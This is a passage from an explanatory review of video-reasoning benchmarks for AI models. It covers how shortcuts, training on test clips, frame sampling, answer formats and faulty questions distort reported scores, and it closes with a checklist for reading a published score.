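Models that take actions as input allow a more direct test of intervention. Hristov and colleagues kept the observed outcome fixed and gave three such models either the action that had produced it or the opposite one. The wrong action raised the error of all three, so their predictions depend on the action as well as the visual input. But colour changes raised the error too. In one comparison, a colour change and a wrong action altered the picture by about the same amount, but the colour change raised one model's error 16 times as much and another's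 six times as much.

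## What besides causal reasoning can raise or lower a score?

A model can score higher without better causal reasoning if the test contains shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that lead to right answers, or if the model has trained on the test's material. A model that reasons well can still lose points if it misreads the footage, receives too few frames, or faces an awkward answer format or a faulty question.

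### Nearly identical videos with opposite answers

MVPBench, a benchmark from Meta, tests models on pairs of videos, which makes most shortcuts useless. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, collected 55,000 multiple-choice examples from nine sources, including first-person footage, robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics. Each video is paired with a nearly identical one that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For example, ball A might touch ball B in one clip and stop just short of it in the other.

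With two possible answers, a model that guesses at random gets each video right 50% of the time and both videos in a pair right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A model that ignores the videos and always gives the same answer to the same question gets exactly one video right in every pair, so its paired accuracy is 0%. The table compares ordinary and paired accuracy.

| What the model does | Single videos right | Pairs right |
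|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every video | 50% | 25% |
| Ignores the videos and repeats its answer | 50% | 0% |
| Understands 40% of pairs, guesses on the rest | 70% | 55% |
| Understands 40% of pairs, repeats its answer on the rest | 70% | 40% |

People scored 92.9% on MVPBench, and the best open model scored 40.2%. A model with that paired score could have an ordinary accuracy of up to 70.1%, which would look respectable on a two-option test. CausalVQA's pairs are less strict, because both versions of a question have the same right answer.

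Paired scoring doesn't make a question causal, because a model that accurately detects whether the balls touched gets both videos right without reasoning about causes.

Many other video benchmarks are easier to answer from the text. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video benchmarks, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 the questions and options without the videos. Among the 98 benchmarks that had passed an earlier check on the answer options, the better of the two models beat the reference accuracy on four. A single run without the videos is usually enough, because *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found little variation across five such runs of Gemini 3.6 Flash on each of six benchmarks.

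Careful question design can remove the clues in the text. *SYNCR* (2026), a simulated benchmark that requires comparing several videos, balances the right answers across option letters and avoids sets of wrong options that would reveal the right one. No model tested without the videos beat chance on any task by more than the margin of error, not even GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models.

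### Training a model to avoid shortcuts

A shortcut in the training data can also make a model worse at the reasoning it was meant to learn. In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted CLEVRER's counterfactual questions into two groups. "Observational" questions can be answered by describing the original clip, because removing the object doesn't change the answer. In "inferential" questions, removing the object changes what happens, as when a blue cylinder stands between a red sphere and a grey cylinder. They classed 13,674 of the 18,473 training questions (74%) as observational, which is close to the earlier estimate that removing the object leaves the answer unchanged in about 71% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions.

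They then trained a model with three billion parameters on 1,000 of these questions using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference model. After training, accuracy on inferential questions fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while accuracy on observational questions held steady or rose.

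The fall is too large to be sampling error, since the validation set has 1,224 inferential questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model unlearned real reasoning. The data fit that explanation, but a blind baseline on the same questions would help show how much of the original 73.9% came from reasoning.

The validation set also has 11,524 observational questions, so inferential questions make up only 9.6% of it. A 10.8-point fall on them therefore lowers the overall score by about one point.

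To prevent this, Wu and colleagues developed VideoThinker, which trains in two stages:

1. They train a "bias model" on observational questions only, picked out automatically from CLEVRER's collision records, so that it becomes good at the shortcut.
2. They train the main model on the full mix of questions, but replace GRPO's usual penalty with a reward for answering differently from the bias model.

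The resulting model, VideoThinker-R1, scored 79.1% on CLEVRER, 14.2 points more than the same model trained with GRPO. The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts. If the 79.1% covers the same mix of questions as the validation set, raising inferential accuracy from 63.1% to 100% would have added only 3.5 points, so most of the gain must have come from questions that Wu and colleagues class as answerable by the shortcut. Scoring the two groups of questions separately is the right way to test whether the method works.

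The score also depends on the format. VideoThinker-R1 got at most 28.43% of questions fully right when the Tsinghua group tested it on CLEVRER. The group required a correct judgment on every option, while Wu and colleagues ask the model to pick one correct answer. Their counts of validation questions match neither the 9,333 counterfactual questions nor the 33,051 options in the original set, which suggests that they reformatted or filtered the questions.

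Training on pairs, which MVPBench uses for testing, may be a simpler remedy. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares two models with two billion parameters, both trained on the same number of examples from each source and with each answer. The first model's training data included each scene at most once, while the second's included the same scene several times with different answers. On new pairs of videos that differed in the ratio of two speeds, the first model got both videos right 84.4% of the time and the second 96.7%. Comparing speeds requires observation, not counterfactual reasoning, so this doesn't show that paired training would help with counterfactuals.

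### Models that have trained on the test's clips

Training on a benchmark's clips changes what the score measures, even if the test questions were not used in training. VideoThinker-R1 trained on CLEVRER questions, so its 79.1% measures how well a model learns a narrow type of scene from examples. That score is comparable with those of other systems trained on CLEVRER, such as Aloe, but not with GPT-5.5's.

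Wu and colleagues describe CLEVRER as widely used for training video reasoning models, so Video-R1 and Chain-of-Frames, two other open models in the Tsinghua comparison, may also have been trained on it. Chain-of-Frames did far better on predictive questions than on counterfactual ones. If it was trained on CLEVRER, its high predictive score mostly shows that it learned how CLEVRER's objects slide and collide. If it wasn't, the score is much better evidence of a general ability to predict motion. We can find out which is true from the models' lists of training data, but not from their scores.

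Training on CLEVRER's public validation questions would be more serious, because the Tsinghua group took its test from that set.

Benchmarks also share footage. CausalVQA, CounterVQA and SCP all use clips from Ego-Exo4D, and COVER, a benchmark described below, uses some from CLEVRER. Meta keeps CausalVQA's answers private, which prevents training on the answers but not on the clips. In the dataset described in *MASS* (2026), about 1.5% of the 4,350 videos appear in both the training and test sets because the source datasets already overlapped. The two sets share no questions about those videos, so the overlap is probably harmless.

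A model can even raise its score by using the answers to a test's other questions. *Video-Index* includes programs that answer each question by looking up similar earlier questions and their answers, without any video. As the programs stored more earlier answers, the advantage of having the video shrank. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness in VSI-Bench.

### Does the model fail to see or to infer?

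A model that misjudges where a ball is will also misjudge what the ball hits, and its wrong answer looks like a failure of causal reasoning. Two benchmarks are meant to separate perception errors from reasoning errors, one by splitting questions into steps and the other by showing models the answer.

*Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces COVER, which has 2,923 sets of questions. Each set contains an ordinary question about a clip, a counterfactual question, and one or more sub-questions about facts that the counterfactual answer depends on. In one example, a boy performs a series of actions, and the counterfactual question is what order they would be in if the video ran backwards. The sub-questions are which action would then come first and which would come last.

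GPT-4o got 70.3% of the ordinary questions right, 45.9% of the counterfactual ones and 56.9% of the sub-questions. Zhou and colleagues report a strong correlation between sub-question accuracy and counterfactual accuracy and conclude that better reasoning would make video understanding more robust.

The overall scores of their 16 models support this only weakly. The correlation between the two scores is 0.61, but it falls to about 0.13 without the two weakest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and VILA-U-7B. Sub-question accuracy correlates more strongly with accuracy on the ordinary questions (0.84), so it may mostly reflect general video understanding. VILA1.5-7B had the third-best counterfactual score (57.3%) but one of the lowest sub-question scores (53.2%), so it must often have reached the right answer without the steps that were supposed to lead to it.

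A better test is to give models the steps, as COVER does. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9% with human-written sub-questions in the prompt, about the same as when it was allowed to reason step by step (58.6%). When the prompt also included answers to the sub-questions, its accuracy rose to 68.1%, and InternVL2.5-78B gained a similar amount. VideoLLaMA3, a smaller model, gained nothing. So the larger models were missing some of the facts they needed, but even with the answers they got about a third of the counterfactual questions wrong. COVER doesn't show whether the missing facts were visual, because working out which action comes first in a reversed video takes both observation and inference.

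*SCP* has a cleaner design, in which the model sees only the part of each clip before or after a cut-off point. The questions are about positions, distances or movements in the hidden part, such as where the food will be once someone tips a bowl over a plate. People got 89.6% right and GPT-5, the best model tested, got 66.2%.

To separate seeing from inferring, the designers tested three small open models in several ways. In one test, they showed the models the hidden footage, so the models didn't need to predict anything. In another, they replaced the visible footage with a detailed written description. The table gives accuracy in percent.

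| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.0 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Description of the visible part | 46.8 | 41.2 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Visible part (the normal test) | 47.5 | 50.5 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Hidden part | 55.0 | 58.6 | 43.7 | 52.4 |

The models' main difficulty was reading positions and movements from the footage, although the designers conclude from comparing 52.4% with 44.6% that the main bottleneck is spatial causal reasoning rather than perception. When shown the hidden footage, the models no longer had to infer anything, yet they gained only five points and still got nearly half the questions wrong. People, who had to predict from the visible part, got nine in ten right. The low score with written descriptions doesn't show that reasoning failed, since a description can leave out the detail that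 matters.

These models also make little use of the footage. They averaged only four points higher with the video than with the question alone. *SCP* also reports that playing the clips backwards lowered their score by less than two points, and that they did at least as well with a single frame from the cut-off point as with the whole visible part. Larger models do better on the normal test, but the designers did not show them the hidden footage, so the relative importance of seeing and inferring may be different for GPT-5.

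*CausalSpatial* (2026) describes a similar test on collisions with Qwen3-VL-30B, a mid-sized open model. Adding real frames of what happened next raised accuracy from 47.0% to 60.6% on one level of the task and from 30.2% to 52.1% on another. This gain of 14 to 22 points is evidence that the model had trouble predicting the outcome, but it still got 39% to 48% of the questions wrong, which is evidence that it also had trouble reading the frames.

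### Sorting 8,573 failures by cause

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined models' wrong answers to find what caused them. Their benchmark, HSS, has 522 questions about photos and silent clips. To answer, a model has to infer something that isn't shown, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone stopped running after a bus. Models answer in their own words. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%.

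The researchers sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models into three main groups:

- **Perception (53%):** the model misread something visible, such as which way a fish was facing.
- **Latent inference (41%):** it missed or misread something that the scene only implied, such as a motive or an earlier event.
- **Reasoning (5%):** it had the facts right and drew the wrong conclusion.

Claude Opus 5 assigned every label. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture or the model's reasoning, and picked one main cause from a list. Guo and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They did compare three AI judges from different companies, which agreed more than 95% of the time on whether answers were right, but the comparison did not cover why answers were wrong.

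Some labels are easy to assign from the text alone. Asked whether the chains between some horses and a plough are bearing weight, GPT-6 Astra answered that they hang slack. The reference answer is that they are taut, so the model misread the picture. Other cases are ambiguous. Asked why a man in green isn't crossing a road, GPT-6 Sol answered that he is walking with a parade, but he has stopped to photograph it. The two answers don't show whether the model missed the phone in his hands or saw it and misjudged his purpose.

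This probably makes reasoning errors look rarer than they are. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged about 40 tokens (pieces of words), after nearly 2,900 tokens of reasoning. If it saw the scene correctly but reasoned badly, its short wrong answer would often look like a misreading of the scene.

The split also depends on how failures are grouped. The most common single cause, missing the decisive clue, accounts for 21% of failures and is classed as latent inference, but it is arguably a failure of perception. If it counted as perception, the split would be about 74% perception, 20% latent inference and 5% reasoning.

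The reasoning share is also low because the designers excluded questions that need calculation or expert knowledge. The 5% therefore can't be applied to a benchmark like CLEVRER, where a question may require working through several collisions. Gemini scored at chance on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions when it was given accurate object paths but no simulator, which suggests that accurate perception isn't always enough.

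The broad finding that models often misread ordinary scenes is more reliable than the exact percentages. When Claude Opus 5 worked as an agent that could crop, enlarge and resample the pictures, its accuracy on 388 of the questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, though it also did far more reasoning. Across four such agents, failures from missed clues fell by 29%, but the agents mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects that line up in depth as often as before. *MINERVA* (2025), a benchmark of complex questions about videos, reports a similar pattern, with most errors coming from failing to find the right moment, followed by misreading the picture. Logical errors were less common. Alavi reached a similar conclusion about VRR-QA, the benchmark of film clips.

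### Frames the model never received

Many models receive a small sample of a video's frames, and they can't reason about events missing from that sample. COVER's videos average 294 frames, and every model got 16. On CLEVRER, the Tsinghua group gave some models frames about 0.6 seconds apart.

Suppose ball B leaves its collision with ball A at 2 m/s and the cup is a metre away. B reaches the cup in half a second, so its whole journey can fall between two of the frames the model receives. Those frames show A approaching and then a fallen cup. Without B's speed, the clearest clue to B's mass, the model has to infer the mass indirectly from where A ends up.

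Guo and colleagues measured the effect by giving four models between 10 and 500 frames for each of HSS's 234 video questions. The frames always covered the whole clip. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 10 frames | 100 frames | 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 27.4 |

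All four models did worst on HSS with 10 frames. GPT-6 Astra gained almost 18 points, and the ranking of the others would change little. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, so only GPT-6 Astra's gain is clearly real. A comparison between one model given 10 frames and another given the full video could therefore be off by as much as the gap between two generations of models. HSS clips have a median length of 76 seconds, much longer than CLEVRER's, so the size of the effect may be different on CLEVRER.

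Extra frames help only if a model can use them. On SCP, the small models did as well with one frame as with the whole visible part of the video. Testing a model at several counts shows whether its score is still rising at the frame count the benchmark uses.

### Answer formats and faulty questions

Changing the answer format can affect a score as much as changing the model. On *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, six models that weren't shown the video answered 1% to 11% of open-ended questions correctly. They did better on multiple-choice questions because the options suggest possible answers, even though the benchmark gives credit only if a model picks the right option in every tested ordering of the options.

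Question format can also make one set of questions look harder than another. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026) compares questions about one video with questions that require several, and models scored 22.5 points lower on average on the second kind. But the two sets had different shares of questions with more than one correct option. Among questions with a single correct option, the gap was 14.6 points, so about a third of the apparent effect came from the format.

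A model's preference for one answer can raise or lower its score, depending on how often that answer is correct. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) describes a test with true and false claims about films. Some models had high overall accuracy mainly because they tended to call claims false, so they did well on the false claims and badly on the true ones. The problem showed up when models got credit only for judging both claims in a pair correctly.

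The mix of questions also affects scores. One task type accounts for 47.2% of *Moment-Video*'s overall score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trails Qwen3.5-27B by 1.5 points on the overall score but leads by 1.6 points when every task type counts equally.

Faulty questions mostly lower the scores of strong models. If 5% of the answers in a yes/no test are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, while a guesser still scores 50%. Checking questions takes a lot of work. For HSS, three rounds of review reduced 3,466 draft questions to 522, mostly because the answer was already visible or reviewers didn't agree on it. SCP's reviewers flagged questions with an unclear point of view and questions that the visible footage already answered. One drawback of strict filtering is that it can widen the gap between people and models, as it did in CausalVQA.

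### Reading a reported score

A few checks go a long way towards interpreting a published figure. The table applies them to GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% on HSS.

| Check | GPT-6 Astra on HSS |
|---|---|
| What would guessing score? | Close to zero on most questions, since there are no options, but about half on questions with two possible answers |
| What does the model score blind? | 6.6%, though the prompt for this test told it not to guess, so the text may give away more than that |
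| Could it have trained on the material? | The questions are new, but the photos and clips come from the public web |
| What earns credit? | Meeting every requirement in the marking guide, as judged by an AI model; three different judges gave 50.8% to 54.2% |
| What did the model receive? | Up to 500 frames of each clip, without sound |
| How well do people do? | 93.1%, answering in their own words like the models |
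| How much of the test is causal? | 134 of the 522 questions are about time and causes, and 33 of those are about what is physically driving an event |
| How precise is the score? | Within about four points overall, and about eight for the 134 questions |

The blind score is 47 points lower, so the model clearly uses the pictures. The model's score is much weaker evidence of causal reasoning. It got 58.2% on the 134 questions about time and causes, compared with 97.0% for people, and some of those questions depend on details such as which way something is facing. It got about 20 of the 33 questions about physical causes right (61%). With so few questions, the margin of error is about 17 points, so a newer model would have to get roughly 28 right to show an improvement that is unlikely to be luck.
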